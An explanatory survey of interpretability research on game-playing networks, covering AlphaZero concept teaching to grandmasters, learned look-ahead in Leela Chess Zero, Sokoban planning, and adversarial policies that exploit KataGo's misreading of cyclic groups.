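Students trained on prototypes learned faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the paper's plotted examples, the student was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into its training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it agreed with the teacher as often as a version with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

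The comparison also filters out directions that only track who is winning. Such a direction could satisfy the inequality, because AlphaZero's preferred line usually leads to positions that it evaluates as better. But the direction would fit nearly every position, so its prototypes would teach a student no more than random positions do.

However, the students that trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some prototypes may be better teaching material regardless of the concept they share. Testing a student on prototypes of a different concept would show how specific its improvement was to the concept it trained on.

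### Is it new to people?

To measure novelty, Schut and colleagues ran the AlphaZero network on positions from its own games and from games between grandmasters. For each set, they calculated the rank of the network's activity, which is the number of independent directions in which the activity varies.

| | AlphaZero's games | Grandmasters' games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 |
| Layer 19, the end of the main body | 8,269 | 7,857 |
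| Layer 23, part of the policy output | 6,771 | 6,544 |

Positions from AlphaZero's games vary slightly less than positions from human games in the input, but more inside these two layers. The researchers took this as a sign that the layers hold concepts absent from human games, and searched for them there. They call rank an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and the 412 extra directions in layer 19 certainly don't correspond to 412 new concepts.

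They then gave each concept a novelty score. They took the k most important directions in the activity from each set of games, and measured how closely a combination of them could reproduce v:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of k tested. About 24 of every 1,000 candidate directions had passed the teaching test, and this second test removed 27.1% of those, leaving 17 or 18.

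The novelty score compares games. It doesn't measure what people know, and the only direct evidence of that comes from asking them. An idea could therefore pass as novel even if grandmasters understand it but rarely play it because it is too risky or takes too long to calculate at the board.

### Four grandmasters and their scores

The paper describes the four players only as current or former world champions. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's 2024 post about the research, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already reviewed AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues.

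Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with no overlap between players. The study had three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles for each concept, giving a move and describing their thinking.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles, again four for each concept.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

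| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching (25%) and 24 of 51 after it (47%). The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16, but a score of 7 out of 15 makes it 9 points.

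The players liked the positions, calling AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice" and some of the moves "something new". One described the positions as "very complicated", and another comment, made after seeing AlphaZero's solution, was that the idea is "hard to spot".

### A bishop that takes a detour

In one of the published puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can drive it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn is on h6.

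In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves the other knight, which opens a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White then goes on developing pieces, and no checkmate follows. White is still better because Black's pawn on h6 has left the king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

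The grandmaster also missed the second published puzzle for this concept, in which White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to White's own king several moves later. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said that the pawn advance "is not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

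Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles involve using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a lasting advantage, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they admit that the exact link isn't clear. They also built a graph of how the concept's direction relates to known concepts. They found connections to recapturing pieces and to space, the amount of territory a side controls, which give a rough idea of the concept but not a definition.

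Existing words may be unable to define a new concept taken from AlphaZero. If the concept is new, any description in familiar terms will make it sound like something players already know. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) also warns that people's biases affect how they judge whether a machine's concept matches a human one. A direction in the network's activations that represents no single concept would also be hard to describe, so this difficulty doesn't show that the network has learned a new concept.

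### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

All four players did better in the last phase. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, this would still happen one time in sixteen.

In the analysis by concept, scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call this gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because an average of 0.85 from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be significant, but much less clearly. Among the ten concepts where scores changed, chance alone would produce eight or more rises about 5% of the time. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

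Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so one unusually easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles in the last phase, but it can't ensure that such small sets are equally difficult. The researchers list differences in difficulty among the possible confounders, along with "overthinking", which could have lowered some scores.

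A more serious problem is that the players may have learned something general about AlphaZero. The puzzles came from positions where even a slightly weaker version of the network preferred another move, so the natural move was often wrong. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player could improve by distrusting their first instinct and looking for a quiet alternative. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement, but reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas, so the puzzles were less likely to prime them than to prime weaker players.

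That is plausible, but a control could have tested it. The researchers used one for the networks, training some students on random positions. They could similarly have tested each grandmaster on another player's concepts as well. If scores rose equally on concepts the player had never studied, the improvement was general rather than specific to the concepts taught.

Because AlphaZero's move is the standard, an equally good alternative would also count as a mistake, and a player who learned to predict AlphaZero could score higher without playing better chess. This matters less where only one move works. In another published puzzle, for example, most players would continue attacking the king with a rook, but White keeps the advantage only by retreating the queen and regrouping on the other side of the board.

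According to the Lichess post, missing concepts were probably not the problem. Strong players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move in the variations. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is a standard idea, as the researchers say, but to see why it is worth doing here, a player has to calculate the queen sacrifice and judge the resulting position.

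This objection explains the players' low scores before the teaching better than their improvement after it, because they probably did not get much better at calculating during the study. They may instead have learned which moves are worth calculating, such as a queen sacrifice without an immediate attack. That would be real learning, but more like improving a policy than acquiring a new concept.

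*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a person a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes. Researchers would measure how well the person can predict whether the concept is present in new positions. A player could pass this test without calculating the right move, so a good score would be stronger evidence of having learned the concept than finding the right move would be.

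### Later work in chess and Go

No one appears to have repeated the grandmaster experiment. The researchers released the puzzles but not the individual answers, and AlphaZero's code and games are still not public.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied a related method to the open-source Leela Chess Zero. He trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of positions, one from the line that search preferred and one from an inferior line. Some features had to represent what the two positions shared, and others had to represent how they differed. Among the features he picked by hand, one seemed to mark piece safety and another marked threats involving rooks.

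Together, though, the features barely distinguished better lines from worse ones. When a classifier used them to label a position as part of the preferred line, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if both kinds were equally common. Some features had also become lookup tables for particular lines. These results suggest that few of the differences between good and bad lines reduce to a general concept that is easy to extract. They are consistent with the AlphaZero result, because Schut and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each candidate concept and discarded nearly all of them.

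*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess positions. Chess960 shuffles the back row, so familiar piece arrangements would help less. If a direction still picked out positions that call for the same kind of plan, it would be more likely to represent a general idea.

The most recent extension, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026), includes Go but doesn't examine the inside of a network. Press and Golubev asked language models to explain why Stockfish prefers one chess move to another. Each explanation is a short program that checks for a property, or motif, that should be present in positions that follow the better move and absent in positions that follow the worse one. The language models often found a difference unrelated to the advantage, such as a black pawn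 on a particular square.

To catch motifs that depend on irrelevant details, Press and Golubev added positions that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. These look much like the good positions, so an irrelevant detail will usually appear in both. With direct prompting, the best of eight language models scored 17% on unseen positions. When the models first collected motifs and tested each one on 200,000 positions, the best score rose to 30%. Adding similar-looking bad positions could also help show whether AlphaZero's concept directions depend on incidental details.

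Many of the motifs are familiar, such as a lead in material or having both bishops. A language model must also be able to write each motif as a program, so the method is better suited to explaining moves in known terms than to finding concepts that people lack. Fifteen titled chess players preferred its explanations to those from direct prompting 60% of the time (95% interval 49% to 71%). Press and Golubev report that the method also finds useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi, but their judges were chess players. No one has tested whether professional Go players could learn a new concept taken from inside a Go network.

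### What search contributes and what the network holds

The AlphaZero study uses search to decide which line is better, then contrasts the better and worse lines to find a direction in the network's activity. In the teaching test, both teacher and student choose moves using the policy alone, without search, so the student can only have learned something that the teacher's network already contained. Much of that knowledge, like the rest of AlphaZero's policy, came from imitating earlier searches.

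The grandmasters, by contrast, learned from lines found by search, which showed them the reason for a move as well as the move.

The method doesn't establish how much of a plan the network represents before search begins, because its inequality compares activity in positions after the first move, once search has played out the lines. In the bishop puzzle, the network might evaluate White's position as good only once the queen sacrifice is on the board, or it might already represent the sacrifice in some form when it first outputs the bishop move to g5. To find out, researchers would need to look for later moves in the network's activity at the starting position, then change that activity to see whether the first move depends on them.

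## Look-ahead inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network works out later moves while evaluating a single position.

They studied T82, the older Leela network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained to imitate searches guided by an earlier Leela network. This training favours looking ahead, because the number of visits a search gives a move depends on what it finds several moves later. A network that can work out those later moves will predict the visits better.

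T82 holds a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In the last layer, the score for a move depends only on the numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also keeps information about later moves on the squares involved, which gave them specific squares to check for each move. They count each player's turn as one move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next turn.

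### Choosing the puzzles

People don't calculate in every position, and a network might not either. The researchers therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a winning line of at least three moves, and used a much weaker Leela network to find the difficult ones. This network has only 390,000 parameters, so simple rules of thumb are probably enough for any puzzle it can solve. A puzzle stayed in the set only if:

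- the weak network gave none of the player's moves more than a 10% probability
- T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%
- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that T82 solved because they had to know which line to look for, and a network that fails a puzzle could be following any of many wrong lines. They also required the opponent's reply to be obvious, because the third move would otherwise depend on which reply the opponent chose. They judged difficulty with a weak network rather than Lichess's ratings because those ratings measure how hard a puzzle is for people.

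About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, passed. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a piece the player has just sacrificed. The results therefore apply to sharp tactical positions, and the researchers do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position.

Activation patching also requires a second board for each puzzle, slightly altered so that the winning move no longer works. A program tried a few hundred changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn. It kept only those that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% without greatly lowering the weak network's probability for it, then picked the one that altered the weak network's output least. This ruled out obvious changes, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.

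### One puzzle, square by square

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The altered board differs only at h6, which is on the same file as h4, so the change probably decides whether the rook's check reaches the king.

The researchers ran T82 on the original board but replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. They repeated this for every square and layer and recorded how far the probability of the knight move fell.

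| Layers | Square with the largest effect | Its role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The only square that differs between the boards |
| Middle | h4 | Where the rook gives checkmate on the third move |
| Late | g6 | Where the knight lands on the first move |

The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, since the boards differ at h6 and the network's final score for the knight move depends on g6. The effect at h4 is the evidence for look-ahead, because T82's score for the knight move depends on information held at h4 in the middle layers, even though the two boards are identical there and the move doesn't involve that square.

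The same pattern appeared across the whole set. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they chose the square with the largest effect in each puzzle from the 61 with no special role. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

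The square of the opponent's reply was not unusually important, and the researchers aren't sure why. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, which may be one reason. Another may be that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look worse.

These averages depend on how the program chose the altered boards. A change that spoils the winning move without affecting the weak network probably does so by spoiling the follow-up. If the program had chosen changes at random, the third move's square might matter less.

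### How information gets from h4 to g6

Information about the checkmate on h4 has to reach g6 before the last layer. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights (64 × 64), one for every ordered pair of squares, which set how much information passes from one square to the other. T82 has 24 heads in each layer, or 360 altogether.

When Jenner and colleagues patched one head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting only that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together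 had a much smaller effect.

The head seems to specialise in sacrifices. In puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights together mattered more than the single one. So in those puzzles, T82 must either have other ways of using later moves or look ahead less.

Other heads link squares that a particular kind of piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. T82 could use these heads to work out what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and stopped information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square in place, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences.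 The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece or blocking a random square had little effect.

### Reading the third move with a probe

The probe that Jenner and colleagues used compares two squares at a time. For each square y, it calculates

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ · M · h(a)

Here a is the square where the first move lands, h is the network's activity at a square, and M is a matrix the probe learns. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right 92% of the time on puzzles held back from training. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of T82 with random weights.

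The accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where the opponent often has several reasonable replies and no single third move is correct. The evidence that T82 uses this information comes from the interventions on squares and heads. These interventions had similar effects on its estimate of its winning chances, which comes from the same layers as the policy.

### From the third move to the seventh

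*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the experiments on T82 with longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could predict it only slightly better from T82 than from a network with random weights. Cruz describes this as looking up to seven moves ahead, but also counts each player's turn separately, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth.

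Head 12 in layer 12 is involved in these longer lines too. It carries information back from a later move mainly when the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to and the player's next move is to a different square. This holds whether the sequence occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or, less consistently, 5 to 7. T82 therefore seems to use the same mechanism at different distances. Head 12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head stood out.

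Cruz could also read the opponent's replies from the network's activity, though patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect. He acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn thousands of patterns such as "a capture here allows a check there" and store part of each one on the square where the check would happen. That would produce some of the same patching results. The reuse of one head at several distances and the role of the piece-movement heads make a more general procedure more likely, but no one has described it step by step.

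Look-ahead can also help without reaching the end of a line. A mate in five ends on the ninth move in Cruz's count, yet BT4, Leela's newer network, solves more than half of such puzzles without search. It may look further ahead than T82, or it may recognise a promising first move without working out the rest. The experiments on T82 can't show which is true, and Miłosz and colleagues point out that the networks differ in size.

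### One line or several?

A network looks ahead if it computes a later move and uses it to choose the current one. To search, it would have to follow several lines and compare the positions they lead to. MCTS also uses its results so far to choose which line to examine next.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that T82 looks ahead. They tested for look-ahead along one line, the correct one, and say they did not test whether T82 compares it with others. A post on the forum LessWrong replying to their paper is titled *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, but evidence against search would not by itself be evidence against look-ahead.

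Cruz looked for evidence that T82 also represents a second line of moves. He needed positions where T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted a particular continuation after each. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met these and his other conditions. When he patched the third move's square in one line, T82 often became more likely to choose the first move of the other.

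This suggests that T82 represents both lines and that each line's representation supports its own first move. But the two first moves share most of the probability, so weakening one automatically makes the other more likely. The result therefore doesn't show that T82 compares the lines before its final output. Head 12 carried information along each line separately, and there was no sign that it passed information between them. The groups of puzzles were also small, and the largest had only 111.

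*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports something similar in BT4, where the features that support different candidate moves form largely parallel pathways. The evidence so far supports look-ahead along more than one line at once, with the moves competing at the output. This form of comparison is limited, as none of these experiments found the network returning to a line because another had turned out badly, which MCTS does.

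### What each layer would play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined how T82's preferred move changes across its layers, numbered 0 to 14. They passed the activity from each layer to the network's policy output, skipping the computations in between, and had the resulting players compete.

| Activity taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
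| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the complete network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers add 1,151 rating points, more than all the earlier layers combined. The steep rise starts at layer 12, where T82 brings information from the third move's square to the first move's square, though this may be a coincidence. The ratings probably understate what the middle layers have computed, because the policy output was trained to read only the last layer. For example, information about a checkmate could already be present on h4 without affecting the score of the move to g6.

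In one mate-in-two position, the network first ranked queen moves highest, then captures in the early layers, and checks by layer 9. At layer 12 it ranked a quiet rook move highest, and only the final output put the winning knight sacrifice first. All the earlier top choices were losing moves.

Sometimes T82 finds the right move at an intermediate layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, which they call forgotten puzzles. In 87% of them the winning line includes a sacrifice, and in 68% T82 plays a quiet move instead.

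An intermediate layer could find a solution without looking ahead, because most of the solutions are checks or captures and the earlier layers favour aggressive moves. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, setting the single weight in head 12 to zero cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So T82 was looking ahead along the winning line even though it chose another move.

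Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They adjusted the activity in layer 13 so that T82 gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved before, which raised its score from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

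With the same adjustment, T82 also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment doesn't just uncover solutions the network had already found. Bold moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a bolder network would solve more puzzles even if it calculated no better. The experiment shows that a general preference for safety affects which move T82 plays, but not that this preference is the only reason it forgets solutions.

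The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average. These positions probably never came up in training, and preferring safe moves is sensible in most positions that did. In 97% of the puzzles, T82's value output was also higher after the winning move than after the move T82 chose. This may help explain why Leela's networks play better when they choose moves by value.

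*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which has eight layers and takes the rating of the player it imitates as an input. It measured the average depth of the attention heads that most affect a move. Raising the rating input from 700 to 2,500 shifted this average 0.88 of a layer deeper for moves where a knight attacks the king and queen at once. But even for blunders the average shifted 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer deeper, and it shifted no further for mates in three than for mates in one. The shift seemed to depend on the kind of tactic rather than the number of moves to calculate, so depth in the network shouldn't be equated with how far ahead it looks.

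### A comparison with Sokoban

Researchers have a more detailed account of planning in networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation of the network's plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level, and the network sometimes moves its character in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing such a plan inside a Sokoban network can steer the network's actions.

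*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network that solves box-pushing puzzles builds its plans. Parts of the network's activity represent pushing a box in a particular direction from a given square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and marks obstacles with negative values. No one has explained how Leela looks ahead in this much detail.

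The Sokoban networks are recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly and carry their activity from one step to the next. T82 passes a position through its 15 layers once and can't run extra steps for a hard one. A Sokoban plan also doesn't have to account for an opponent's replies. The Sokoban results show that training can produce planning in a network without a built-in search, but they aren't evidence that a chess network can plan 50 moves ahead.

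### Calculation with search switched off

Leela's raw network may look ahead even without search, so the gap between its ratings with and without search does not separate the contribution of calculation from that of pattern recognition.

It is unclear how much of T82's strength comes from looking ahead. The experiments used positions where looking ahead was especially likely to matter, and most positions in a game aren't like that. A better test would be to disable the mechanism for whole games and measure how many Elo points the network loses. This would be difficult, because the piece-movement heads probably have other uses and T82 doesn't rely on a single head.

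Strong play by a raw network also doesn't prove that it has learned abstract concepts. T82 could choose the knight move to g6 because it has calculated the checkmate on h4, without representing king safety in general. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could use a general concept of king safety to select which checks to examine further.

Search can still correct the network when the network's own look-ahead fails to determine its move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine solves forgotten puzzles if it searches enough. It needs more search with the policy from T82's last layer than with the policy from the layer before, because the last layer gives the winning move too little probability. In puzzles that T82 already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

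## Ladders and cyclic groups: positions that Go networks misjudge

Go programs that beat every professional still misjudge some positions that a beginner can read correctly. These positions therefore test whether a network's concepts still work outside normal games. Researchers have looked most closely at ladders and at chains of stones that close into a ring.

### Ladders

A ladder starts when a chain has only one liberty left, a state called atari. The defender extends the chain and gains a second liberty. The attacker fills one of the two, putting the chain back in atari a little further along a diagonal. Neither side has any other sensible move. If the chase reaches the edge of the board, the defender loses the whole chain. If it reaches another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the chain escapes and the attacker's stones are left full of weaknesses. According to xela's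 *How LZ reads out ladders*, reading a ladder can take about 60 moves. People rarely calculate them all and instead look along the diagonal to see whose stone comes first.

A network has to do something similar using layers that each combine a point only with its immediate neighbours. Information about a ladder breaker 15 points away along the diagonal therefore has to pass through at least 15 layers. AlphaGo Zero's networks had enough layers, but the layers don't share weights, so each layer has to learn its part of the tracing separately.

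Search doesn't easily correct the network's misjudgment of ladders. A search needs at least 60 visits to reach the end of a 60-move ladder, even if every visit extends the ladder. Until then, all its values come from the network, which may misjudge the outcome at every move.

The AlphaGo Zero paper reports that the program learned ladders surprisingly late in training, although they are among the first things people learn in Go. Tian and colleagues reported in 2019 that their program, ELF OpenGo, learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with KataGo's creator David Wu, say that many Go networks have trouble with ladders, even with thousands of playouts per move.

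KataGo uses a hand-written routine to read ladders and passes the results to the network as input. Its liberty inputs address a related problem, in which networks overlook that a very large chain is in atari. These solutions work only for weaknesses that a programmer knows about and can write code for. For the flying dagger, a notoriously complicated opening, KataGo's developers instead added a large collection of variations to the training. FAR AI's transformer player had no such training, and the weakness seems to have reappeared when the professional Ryan Li played the opening against it.

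### How Leela Zero detects a ladder breaker

In *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (2023), Haoxing Du looked for the parts of Leela Zero's network that handle ladders. Du chose Leela Zero because, unlike KataGo, it does not receive information about ladders as input. The network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, where a channel holds one number for each point on the board. Du studied the network without search.

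Du used activation patching and found that a small part of the network causes its judgement of whether a ladder breaker is present. One channel matters far more than the rest, and it appears almost as early as it could, given how far information can travel in the first few layers.

Leela Zero therefore has a compact internal quantity for this property and uses it, but a dedicated mechanism can still be unreliable. In a comment on Du's study, Wu points to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari. He takes them as a sign that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a correct general method for counting liberties.

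### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Programmers knew about ladders before neural networks played Go well. To look for unknown weaknesses, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed KataGo network called Latest. They rated Latest, playing without search, at the level of a weak professional.

The adversary's training resembled AlphaZero's, with three main changes:

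- It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from positions where it was its own turn.
- Its search chose its own moves in the usual way but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.
- It started from random play against early, weak KataGo networks and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Later stages gave KataGo more and more search.

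The adversary's own network was small, with 6 blocks compared with Latest's 40.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against Latest, a KataGo network, when Latest played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train Latest. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the rules that Wang and colleagues used, the game ends when both players pass, and stones that a human player would call dead still count unless the opponent has captured them. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed without capturing those stones, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's apparent territory did not count.

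In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by an average of 86. The researchers had turned off the options that make KataGo follow human conventions, under which the players agree on which stones are dead, and it had trained with the rules they used. Those conventions therefore probably don't explain the error.

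A little search defeats this trick. When KataGo's search examines a pass, it also examines the adversary's pass in reply. These two passes end the game, so the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate and finds the loss by looking only two moves ahead. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% at 16, and it could not beat KataGo at 32 or more.

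Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that forbids passing until it can no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained another. The second adversary found the weakness with rings, called cyclic groups, and it also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
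| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the difference between them could be chance. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer. The adversary used 600 visits, and more visits did not help it.

Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training Latest, mainly because KataGo's searches required so much computation. The adversary played only about a million games, compared with 57 million for Latest. A version trained with about half as much computation as the final adversary already won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits.

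The adversary beats a program that beats professionals, but it can't be winning through general skill. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### A ring that KataGo treats as safe

In a typical game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary plays badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances exceeds 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that connect into a closed ring. The adversary then spends more than 100 moves surrounding that ring from outside.

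The ring is in danger, but KataGo keeps playing elsewhere. Until move 189, it could have saved the ring with a simple move. The researchers' Go expert thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move before. In some games, the estimate swings back and forth several times before it collapses.

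The adversary learned this method gradually. At first it won by exploiting various errors KataGo made in judging liberties. It then learned to attack large groups that were short of liberties, surrounding them with many stones in atari. These attacks worked only against KataGo without search, because the capture came almost immediately after the decisive mistake. After about 270 million training steps the adversary relied mainly on rings, and towards 500 million it learned to set up captures that came longer after the mistake. It did not regularly beat KataGo with search until then.

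On smaller boards, the adversary built rings and won games only when the board was at least 12 lines wide.

### Pelrine's wins and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help while playing. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a bot run by someone outside the team and the strongest available there at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional should almost never lose to anyone. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

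His plan was to set up a group for the program to surround, surround the resulting ring, and make sure of the capture before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. In one game, the program could no longer save the ring at move 189, but it did not resign until he captured the ring nearly 50 moves later.

These wins show that the weakness isn't tied to one exact sequence of moves and that a strong player can adapt the idea to whatever the program does. Weaker players may be able to as well. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player mentions a 5-kyu amateur who reported using the method successfully, though this is second-hand and includes no details of the games.

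The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without any training against them. Its search used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so the predictions were often wrong. These win rates are low, but a beginner-level program should win none of these games. One of the researchers points out in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the top 250 players.

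Wu ran three independent programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions and found that all of them badly misjudged rings. He suggests that the adversary did worse against other programs because they form rings less often or because it had not trained against them, not because they evaluate rings correctly. People have since used the method to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program.

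### KataGo's countermeasures

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed the training so that 0.08% of self-play games began from positions with a ring in danger. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. As players found more kinds of ring, he added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

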